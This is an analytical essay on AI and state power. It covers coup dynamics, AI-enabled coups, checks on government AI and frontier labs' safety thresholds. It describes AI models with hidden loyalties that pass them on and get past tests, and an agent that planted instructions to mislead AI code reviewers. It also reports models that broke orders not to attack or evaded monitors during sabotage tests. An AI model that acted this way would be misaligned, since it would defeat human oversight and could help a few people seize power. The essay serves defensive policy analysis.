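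Another option is to keep an open-weight model in reserve, since no supplier can withdraw a copy the government already has. If capability doubles every six months and the AI's defensive value rises in proportion, Raschka's estimates of how far open models lag imply that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro would be worth about 210 of the original 300 and Amazon's Ergo about 150. An American agency that feared Chinese tampering would probably choose Ergo, even though it is weaker, because it trusts the supplier more. Either model would be far better than the 40 the government would otherwise have, provided staff had already installed and tested it.

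### People who can still do the work

The state can fall back on a strength of 40 only if its remaining staff can work without AI. If they lose a fifth of their unaided skill each year because the AI now does the work they used to practise, that fallback drops to about 20 after three years. The state's strength in normal use drops only from 340 to about 320, so its leaders may not notice that the fallback has halved.

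A government can end up with fewer people to fall back on without dismissing anyone to make room for AI, if staff leave for other reasons and AI fills the gaps. In August 2025, Nextgov reported that the US federal chief information officer said the Trump administration hoped AI could mitigate staffing losses.

People were the main protection in July. A maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from the fake accounts, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. If the maintainer had left all reviewing to an AI assistant, it might have accepted the malicious code, especially since the agent had also planted instructions meant to mislead such assistants.

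Regular practice would preserve some of these skills. If each office worked without AI one day in 20, the state's average strength would fall by 15, from 340 to 325. Offices could take turns so that they were never all without AI on the same day. These exercises would also show which tasks nobody can do by hand any more, which a government would otherwise learn during an attack.

The government could also keep some of its former staff as a reserve, as armies do with soldiers. If two-thirds of the retired 60 would return in an emergency and could still do their old jobs, the fallback would rise from 40 to 80, enough to stop the attacker of strength 70. The reserve would have to be ready within hours for work such as emergency communications and military orders, while tax assessments could wait several weeks.

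## When those who control the state are the threat

Under the relative definition, anything that strengthens a state's defences counts as an improvement, which works badly when the people who control those defences are the danger. Suppose a president buys armed robots that obey only the president, then uses them to close parliament and arrest the judges. No rebel group could beat the robots, so the country's danger threshold, T(D), may be higher than ever, and AI would then count as having made the country safer.

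A successful coup also changes which AI the definition counts as dangerous. While a general is plotting, AI that helps the general counts as dangerous because it could displace the government. Once the general takes office, the same AI is part of the state's defences, and any AI that could help someone remove the general now counts as dangerous.

This gap mattered less in the past, because rulers and plotters needed a great many people to carry out their orders.

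### Why a coup needs other people

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 (48 per cent) succeeded. In other datasets, the success rate is between 40 and 51 per cent. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010.

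In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied what decides whether a coup succeeds. Officers in Ghana told him that they chose the side they thought would win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their politics had little to do with it. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, says Singh rejects the older view that a coup is like an election in which officers back the side they agree with. He also rejects the view that a coup is like a battle that the more skilful side wins, because both sides want to rule the country intact, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually surrender or flee when they start to lose.

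Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to end up on the same side as most of the others. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that he draws on work about common knowledge, or what everyone knows everyone else knows. This explains why plotters rush to the radio station. If they falsely announce that the army has joined them, officers who expect others to believe the broadcast may join too, making it true within an hour.

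During the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that officers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, cancelled an attack on parliament at the last moment, and soon gave up.

Albrecht and colleagues find that coup attempts from the top of the military are much more likely to succeed than attempts by middle and lower ranks, even though majors and colonels directly command the fighting units. Singh argues that this is because generals have the connections to convince everyone else that the outcome is settled.

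Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians, and points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, they claimed to have the whole army's support, but few believed it once they learned that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel soldiers held much of the city centre until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Turkish rebels seized a television station in 2016 and made the recommended broadcast, but President Erdoğan answered through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These are good objections to Singh's account of how people choose sides, but plotters still need people to follow them, and in all three cases too few did.

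A success rate near one-half is weak evidence of how well governments defend themselves. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk, so the rate reflects what they stand to gain and lose. In a simple version, a plotter who would gain G from success and lose L from failure acts once the chance of success exceeds L/(G + L). If G and L are equal, that threshold is one-half. If AI halved the loss from failure, perhaps by making it harder to trace the leaders, plotters would act at a one-third chance. There would be more coups but a smaller share would succeed, so someone watching only the success rate might conclude that governments had become safer.

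### When soldiers refuse

Coup datasets can miss takeovers by people already in power. Albrecht and colleagues count only attempts by military officers to replace a sitting leader. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list they started from, also count attempts by others within the state. Neither definition covers a president who uses the army against parliament, because both require an attempt to replace the sitting leader.

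South Korea came close to such a takeover in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals from 2026, judges that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 commanders, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. Replacing ten of the commanders with AI that always obeys raises that chance to 35 per cent, and replacing 15 raises it to 59 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, since an officer who hears that others have refused is more likely to do the same. That makes the first few people who might refuse especially important, and a ruler would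 have reason to replace them first.

Open refusal is only part of the protection. Officials can also lose a file, ask for written instructions or take three weeks over a job that needs three days. These delays leave little public record, so they are much harder to count than coups.

### Doing without the people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove the need for all this cooperation. The AI it considers is far more capable than the systems available then. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that do a soldier's job.

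A leader could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to one person. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen automatically, because lawmakers and journalists would object. But a head of state is often the lawful commander of the army and can reasonably ask that its machines follow orders. The army might then train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In a war, it might deploy them before that question was settled.

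AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells the company's AI engineers to make the next model secretly serve him or her. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army buys one of its descendants. This is a form of the tampering described earlier, carried out on the orders of the supplier's own chief executive. Inspecting only the final model may be too late, because the AI that built it could have put great effort into getting it past the tests. In 2025, hiding such a loyalty took a lot of technical work by people who might have talked, and the deception was easy to discover. Automating AI research would remove many of these potential witnesses.

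Finally, a few people could have AI that nobody else can use. If courts, opposition parties and rival companies had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check. But developers use new models internally before releasing them, and they restrict the most dangerous abilities for longer. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees at a company may need access. A handful of executives or officials could then have much better advice on hacking, propaganda and legal loopholes than anyone trying to stop them.

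These advantages reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive who has the only first-rate AI for research could hide a loyalty in an AI system that no outside inspector has the tools to find.

The argument about exclusive access depends on the size of the lead. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and open-weight models trail them by months, so public models show no decisive lead. Forethought's later proposals mention an executive order that gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's lead is unlikely to decide a coup, but if capability doubles every six months, a two-year lead would mean 16 times the capability. Comparisons of public models don't show whether any company has such a lead in private.

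### Which routes need robot soldiers

Forethought describes six main routes to power. Half of them need an army that already uses autonomous weapons:

| Route to power | Needs autonomous weapons already in the army? | Who might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders openly loyal military AI to act | Yes | Human units that intervene |
| Someone activates a hidden loyalty in military AI | Yes | Human units that intervene |
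| Someone hacks the army's AI | Yes | Human units, and engineers who regain control |
| Someone secretly builds a private robot force | No | Anyone who notices the factories |
| Officers stage an ordinary coup with AI's help | No | Other officers |
| A leader removes legal checks one by one | No | Judges, officials and voters |

None of these routes requires AI to replace every soldier, since a few battalions can be enough. Singh's theory suggests how much difference partial replacement could make. Suppose there are ten army units near the capital, and the plotter's own unit moves first. A second unit will join once it sees one moving, but the next two will join only once they see three moving, so the plot stalls at two units.

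Suppose the army had replaced the most reluctant of the ten units with robots that obey the plotter. Two units move at once, and the follower joins them, making three. The two units that were waiting for three then join, making five. If the remaining five units are waiting to see four, five, six, seven and eight units move, respectively, they all join too. Automating a tenth of the force has turned a failure into a complete success. In a more loyal army, where the next units were waiting to see eight, the robots would not have changed the outcome.

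The last two routes in the table don't need robots. One of Forethought's examples is an army whose officers all take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This message would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast, and officers might trust it more.

A leader who removes checks gradually may not need disloyal AI. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI, a president could have every opponent's tax returns examined for mistakes and leave supporters alone. Police AI already seems to reduce protest in China, according to the study of facial recognition.

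Replacing people completely with AI matters more for keeping power than for taking it. A dictator today still needs soldiers, clerks and workers, so strikes can hurt the regime. A ruler whose AI did all their work could ignore a general strike and discard even the allies who helped in the coup. That ruler would have both of Mann's kinds of power, despotic and infrastructural, without needing staff for either. Forethought also compares AI to oil. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to citizens, and a government that could live on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable.

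### A state too strong, or too weak

People also need the state to protect them from everyone else, so weakening it isn't a good answer. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly in balance. Using the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan", which suppresses people's freedoms, and one that is too weak an "absent Leviathan", which can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. Both the state and society keep trying to gain power, so the balance lasts only if each can keep up with the other.

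Suppose liberty survives as long as neither the state nor society is more than twice as strong as the other, and both start at 100. If AI raises the state to 400 while society stays at 100, the state becomes despotic. If society also rises, to 250, the country stays in the corridor with a much stronger state. If armed groups and companies rise to 400 while the state stays at 100, the state is absent. The relative definition counts AI as dangerous only in this last case, even though liberty is also lost in the first.

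In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to AI that can match people at every kind of decision. They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

A state could become despotic partly through better enforcement of laws it already has. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly let them. Once a machine records every violation, a rule written with some leniency in mind applies to everyone without exception. Bullock and colleagues also worry that if an agency replaces thousands of officials with one system, a very small number of people could control all the agency's decisions.

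A state could become absent if AI spreads faster among private groups than through ministries. People might use AI to create false identities, hide money in complicated financial structures or organise an insurgency. Even law-abiding citizens could make a country harder to govern if billions of AI agents acted for them and nobody could track what the agents did.

A weakness of the corridor idea is that "society" covers so many groups. Better AI strengthens both a newspaper and a drug gang, but the newspaper can help restrain a despotic state, while the gang may give that state an excuse for a crackdown. The balance therefore depends on which groups outside the state gain power, and how much.

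Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper, had made a similar argument in two earlier essays. In the first, *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could stop caring about privacy, line their walls and underwear with lead, or set up a powerful agency to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI will present much the same choice, with liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between a surveillance state and collapse. A few dangerous people can lead to controls on everybody. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and airports still search millions of travellers. Hammond considers that response excessive and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year.

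In the second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond expects liberal governments to grow weaker relative to the rest of society. He argues that private firms adopt AI faster and that constitutions restrict them less. For example, if AI could reliably detect lies, the Fifth Amendment would limit the government's use of it, while an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Gallup's finding that public employees use AI about as often as private ones gives his claim about adoption little support so far, though it doesn't cover criminals or the heaviest users.

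Hammond's most useful point is that one failure can lead to the other, because a government that realises it is losing control will be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian way. A state that adopts AI steadily, under rules it has had time to write, may therefore be less likely to become despotic than one that does nothing until it panics.

### Checks on a government's AI

AI that replaces officials who might have refused an order could be built to refuse too. In its 2026 proposals, Forethought supports "law-following AI", which governments would train to obey the law and not just instructions. A minimal version would refuse only requests to help undermine the constitution. In the example with ten army units, if the plotter's own unit consisted of such AI, it would not move. The unit waiting for one other to move would then stay put, and so would all the rest.

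The difficulty is deciding what the law requires when a president and a court disagree. Forethought considers three answers and finds problems with each:

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but those people could have intentions that nobody else knows about.
- It could defer to a committee, such as a supreme court, but the committee could then seize power itself. Today, an army would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government.
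- It could make its own judgement, but it might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would.

Forethought mainly recommends testing the rules on a huge number of strange cases before relying on them. An AI may break even clear rules, as Mythos 5 sometimes did when researchers told it not to attack.

Another approach is to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, or large operations could need several people's approval. If an operation needs approval from three of five officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least three would join is under 1 per cent. But a president who appoints all five can look for people who will agree, so the legislature or the courts should choose some of them. Forethought also suggests that armies buy from several AI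 developers and fit autonomous weapons with a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Other proposals would give courts, legislatures and the public better information and better AI. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would send suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in secret agencies could speak to Congress. Legislators would need AI to make much use of this information. If a government's AI agents performed a million tasks a day, 50 human reviewers who each read 200 records a day would check 1 per cent of the tasks. AI reviewers could check them all, and AI agents leave more written records of their reasoning than human officials do.

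Wide access is harder to arrange, because an AI system that helps a court find a plot may also help a criminal. Forethought would generally give the public access to AI that is good at planning and political strategy. It would first offer AI that is good at hacking to people who protect important systems, under supervision. It would keep weapons research restricted, but have several branches of government oversee it.

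Few of these checks are law in the United States. When the 2026 proposals appeared, a Defense Department directive set the rules on autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules covered general-purpose AI in the military. An executive order required government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but a later president could cancel that too. Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as an opportunity to write such checks into law.

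Contracts offer some protection, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, so it can't see how officials are using its model. A government can also switch suppliers, as the Pentagon decided to do after its dispute with Anthropic. A law covering every supplier would be harder to avoid.

A determined ruler might remove many of these checks on the way to taking power. Forethought replies that many people who seize power are opportunists who would not have tried if it had been difficult. Powerful people also have a reason to agree on checks before they know who will be able to seize power.

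### Would checks slow the defence?

Any check on a government's AI may also slow its response to an attacker whose AI has no such checks. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that bad actors will "run circles around" governments that move too slowly, but that moving too fast risks bringing in AI surveillance. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption and that protecting a democracy is useless if it loses to a foreign rival.

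Under the lag calculation, a legal review that delays each new model by three months lowers the state's threshold by about 29 per cent if capability doubles every six months, and by half if it doubles every three months. A government close to defeat might reasonably refuse to accept a reduction that large.

But many checks have much smaller drawbacks. Keeping a log doesn't delay a response to an attack. Requiring approval from any three of five officials can even be more reliable than requiring it from one particular official. If each official independently has a 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, at least three of the five will answer in that time 99 per cent of the time.

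Some checks also improve defence against outsiders. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders from a president should also refuse some forged orders from a hacker. Buying from several developers protects against an outage at one supplier as well as against AI that is secretly loyal to that supplier's chief executive. Checking insiders and defending against outsiders probably conflict most over whether to combine a country's AI research in one national project. Combining it could protect models from foreign spies and make it easier to slow a race between companies. But it would give a few officials AI that nobody outside the project could match or inspect, so Forethought advises against it unless necessary to reduce other risks.

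### Measuring danger to a constitution

A second yardstick would ask whether AI, or people using it, could overcome a constitutional order. That means the working rules about who may govern, what they may do and how others can remove them. The two yardsticks often agree, but not always:

| Event | Dangerous to the state? | Dangerous to a constitutional order? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers stop soldiers' pay and rebels take a democracy's capital | Yes | Yes |
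| An elected president uses loyal AI to dissolve parliament | No | Yes |
| A company becomes too powerful for the courts, while ministries carry on | No | Yes |
| Citizens use AI to remove a dictator who rules by decree | Yes | No |
| A pathogen kills millions, but the lawful government survives | No | No |

The fourth row is a difficult case for the state yardstick. If AI had existed in July 1944, a system that helped the German plotters would have counted as dangerous under this yardstick, and one that protected Hitler would have counted as a defence. Removing a government is sometimes an improvement. Albrecht and colleagues find that successful coups by officers outside the ruling elite can create an opening for democracy, while coups by top officers rarely do.

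The constitutional yardstick could be written as a second test alongside A > T(D). Let R be what the rulers' own AI can do, and let C be the strength of everything that restrains those rulers, including courts, legislators, journalists and officials who might refuse. The constitution is in danger if R > T(C). Buying AI for the army raises D, which protects the state, but it also raises R, which can endanger the constitution. If the AI replaces soldiers who might have refused an order, the purchase also lowers C.

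The second test is much harder to apply. A laboratory can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but not whether a general will refuse an order or a judge will resist a threat. Many dictatorships also have constitutions that nobody enforces, so an assessor would first have to decide whether the country had a constitutional order to protect. A foreign government might abuse that decision.

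The definition is hardest to apply when change is gradual. A government's fall can usually be dated, but a leader can weaken a constitution through a series of steps that each look legal. A parliament might vote for emergency surveillance after a real attack, renew it every year and then find that no opposition party can organise without the government reading its messages. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about when the constitution failed.

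## How safety thresholds in use today account for defences

AI companies already set their own thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise extra precautions. None of the thresholds discussed here is defined by whether a model could overpower a state. Each still has to compare AI with something, and that choice determines whether better defences would move the threshold.

### Present defences, past dates and amounts of harm

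OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the High level generally needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development too. In hacking, a model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and Critical by finding and exploiting zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the usual ways in. If owners harden their systems further, a model needs more skill to qualify, so these are relative thresholds.

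Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, accounts for defenders' speed as well. One outcome it is meant to prevent is AI exploiting serious flaws before defenders can find and patch them.

For biological weapons, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the "tools available in 2021". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses a past baseline, in its threshold for novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is, for example, a world with access "only to the best AI models as of 2023".

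Fixing the baseline at a past date stops it from rising with each new model. Suppose each of five successive models makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the model before did. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor would see a modest increase each time, but the fifth model would make success 7.6 times as likely as it was at the start.

The date fixes what attackers could do before, and most defences don't affect whether a model reaches the threshold. A new vaccine would make no difference under OpenAI's threshold, which concerns making the weapon, not how many people it would kill. But if every DNA company screened its orders, a novice with AI might no longer be able to make the pathogen, and the model could fall below the threshold.

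OpenAI also applies five tests before it tracks a capability. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools that existed at an earlier date, and OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example. Another is that the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy with feasible measures. This test does depend on defences, because OpenAI would have grounds to stop tracking a capability if the harm unfolds slowly and society finds a way to stop it.

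Other definitions use an amount of harm, as the Carnegie Endowment's tripwires do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI rules, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

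A coup that killed 20 people and damaged little property would reach neither figure. The governance framework lists AI manipulation that undermines democratic processes as a separate risk, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. If Singh is right that coups succeed by convincing officers that everyone else has joined, persuasion could matter more to a government's survival than many of the abilities OpenAI still tracks.

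### The balance of power, and AI inside government

Two thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, come closer to addressing what a state can withstand. One covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself, where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For now, Anthropic assesses this threshold only for AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

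In the lag calculation, doubling the pace halves the delay a state can withstand. The threshold therefore marks a real change in governments' position, even though it does not account for any government's defences.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company made the declaration in an amendment to its share prospectus, and based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. If the company's expectation is right, governments have less time to adopt AI than the pace of recent years suggests.

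The other threshold concerns misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. It applies once such AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and "down the line" in government. Because the threshold depends partly on how people use a model, a defence ministry could cross it by letting a model it already uses control more systems.

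Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that such sabotage won't happen, using evidence such as monitoring and limits on what the AI can access. A supplier would struggle to make that case for a government if its contract prevents it from seeing how officials use its model.

| Threshold | Key words | What it compares AI with | Would better defences move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical hacking | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Present defences | Yes |
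| Meta, hacking | Before defenders can patch | Present defences | Yes |
| OpenAI, High biology | "tools available in 2021" | A past date | Only if they stop people making the weapon |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | A past date | Only if they obstruct making or spreading the weapon |
| OpenAI, for California's law | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | An amount of harm | Yes, if they reduce the expected harm |
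| Anthropic, automated research | "global balance of power" | The earlier pace of AI progress | No |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | "highly relied on" | The user's dependence on it | Yes, if the user limits the AI's access |

### Astra and the meaning of "hardened"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

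Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as future work: "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

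OpenAI said it aimed to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together, and to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. It didn't explain whether improvements in other people's defences would count. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, again concentrates on the company's own precautions, such as isolating models during research and monitoring them after release.

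Those precautions use more computing and can delay work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

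On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first only a small group of testers could use the strongest hacking abilities, and approved defenders were to get access later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in one of the safeguards. Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct, and when researchers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

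OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), later extended to cover GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, applies the same two conditions for Critical as the 2025 framework. It describes tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common tools, but did not suggest how to reach the goal. After 29 hours, Astra could run commands on a computer by attacking a widely used browser, but the version tested lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

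Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. Seven failures are weak evidence that Astra cannot solve them, since a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time.

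OpenAI and Irregular could both be right, because they may have meant different things by "hardened". "Many" is also vague, and one browser and one operating system are only two products, however many people use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 thresholds, called the High level for hacking "pretty vague" and the Critical level "extremely high". A model reached the Critical level in less than a year and a half. OpenAI used the vague wording to be cautious here, but another company could use it to argue that its model does not meet the threshold.

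The standard for a hardened system also changes from year to year. OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found, and passed the findings on to the software's maintainers. If defenders fix enough such flaws, Astra may eventually be unable to break into the kind of system it defeated in 2026. The Critical threshold, read literally, would then no longer apply to it.

### Should the line rise when defences improve?

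Restrictions on AI also hold back defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its limits will stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own weaknesses. That may be worth it while defences are poor. But suppose a model can bring down a country's payments system in 2026, and by 2028 the banks have fixed the flaws and built a separate backup. If the threshold were still set at the 2026 model's ability, the restriction would do more harm than good, because it would keep the model from many of the banks' engineers while criminals downloaded an open-weight equivalent.

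A relative threshold can also fall. If a government dismisses its security staff, a model that used to be safe there may become dangerous, and a fixed threshold would not reflect this. A relative threshold also gives countries a reason to invest in defence, since a country that becomes harder to attack can safely allow its people more capable AI.

The main practical difficulty is that defences are much harder to measure than models. A laboratory can repeat a test on a model many times, but nobody can repeat a national emergency to see how well the defences hold. Tests of models also have errors, and they mostly underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because people later find better ways to use the model. Anyone who raises a threshold may therefore be comparing an estimate of A that is too low with an estimate of T that is too high.

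Some release decisions also cannot be reversed. Suppose a country's threshold is 120 and a developer releases a model of capability 110. Two years later, neglect of the country's defences has lowered the threshold to 100. The developer can restrict the model again if it is closed, but if it is open-weight, thousands of people have copies and the country has to rebuild its defences while under threat. For an open release, the relevant threshold is therefore the lowest one likely while people can still use those copies, with a margin for improvements that others make to the model. This standard is much stricter than one based on today's defences.

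Developers gain from a higher threshold, so they have a motive to find that defences have improved. Suppose three assessors independently estimate a country's threshold, and each is as likely to come out too high as too low. If a company relied on the highest estimate, it would be too high seven times out of eight, even if every assessor was honest.

Companies often revise their policies. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and changed its novel-weapons threshold in May. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the largest change. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that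 if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change "broke promises" on which people had based important decisions.

A clause in OpenAI's framework responds to similar pressure by letting the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, then admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Both policy changes show how competition can loosen a company's commitments, and neither had anything to do with better defences. Companies do sometimes choose the less convenient option. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Anthropic declared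 its research threshold met based on a forecast.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue more broadly that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that a society should make democratically. They say these groups have appealed to an arms race and to speculative existential risks to replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods, making it easier for armed forces to adopt less safe AI. They want military AI to meet the same kind of standards as other safety-critical systems. A relative threshold is open to this kind of misuse. Officials could argue that the country must adopt AI quickly to raise its threshold, and then skip the tests that would show whether the AI weakens the country.

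Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest against raising the amount of risk that people must accept, which is different from raising a capability threshold. Suppose a parliament decides that the chance of an attack stopping pensions for a month must stay below one in 1,000 a year. With this year's defences, a model of capability 50 might bring the risk up to that limit. After the pensions office builds a backup system, it might take a model of capability 80. The capability threshold would then rise without exposing citizens to more risk. If officials instead raised the limit to one in 100 because a rival country was ahead, they would be doing what Khlaaf and Myers West warn about. Keeping the accepted risk fixed and public, and letting only the capability threshold move, would make it harder to pass off one change as the other.

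Defences can also decay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a "potentially temporary advantage". Suppose a regulator raises a threshold from 100 to 140 after good test results, but the level the defences can actually withstand then falls by 10 per cent a year as staff leave and equipment ages. After four years it is about 92, below the original threshold of 100, while the official threshold is still 140. A raised threshold should therefore expire unless new tests support it.

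Raising the threshold for a closed model seems reasonable if the increase expires and is based on independent tests, because a mistake can be partly reversed. The case for raising it is much weaker when the developer runs the tests itself or when the model's weights are about to become public.

### Ways to measure a defence

The most direct way to estimate T(D) would be to build a copy of an important system, such as the one that pays pensions, and have its usual defenders protect it against a series of AI models. If the models from January and June fail to stop the payments and the one from December succeeds, the threshold lies between the capabilities of the June and December models. The tests should include people using the AI, since a person with a model may succeed where the model alone fails.

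A copy never matches the original perfectly, so governments also need test intrusions, in which they hire people to break into the real system under agreed limits. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that in one such test, a two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Testers should also record their failed attempts, because a defence that is breached once in five attempts is much weaker than one that is breached once in 500. Nobody recorded them in the NSA exercise that Slayton asked about.

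Patch times are easier to collect, but their average can be misleading. If 95 offices install an urgent fix in three days and five take 200 days, the average is about 13 days, which looks tolerable. An attacker can look for the five slow offices. A more useful figure is the time until the last important system has the fix.

A government can measure recovery without knowing how an attacker would get in. A treasury could stop using its main payroll system for a weekend and time how long staff need to pay everyone from backups. If they need four days, and soldiers would keep working unpaid for three weeks, an attacker would have to disable the payroll repeatedly to do serious damage. Such a test also covers failures of the government's own AI. It has to allow for an attacker having corrupted the backups, or the result will be too optimistic.

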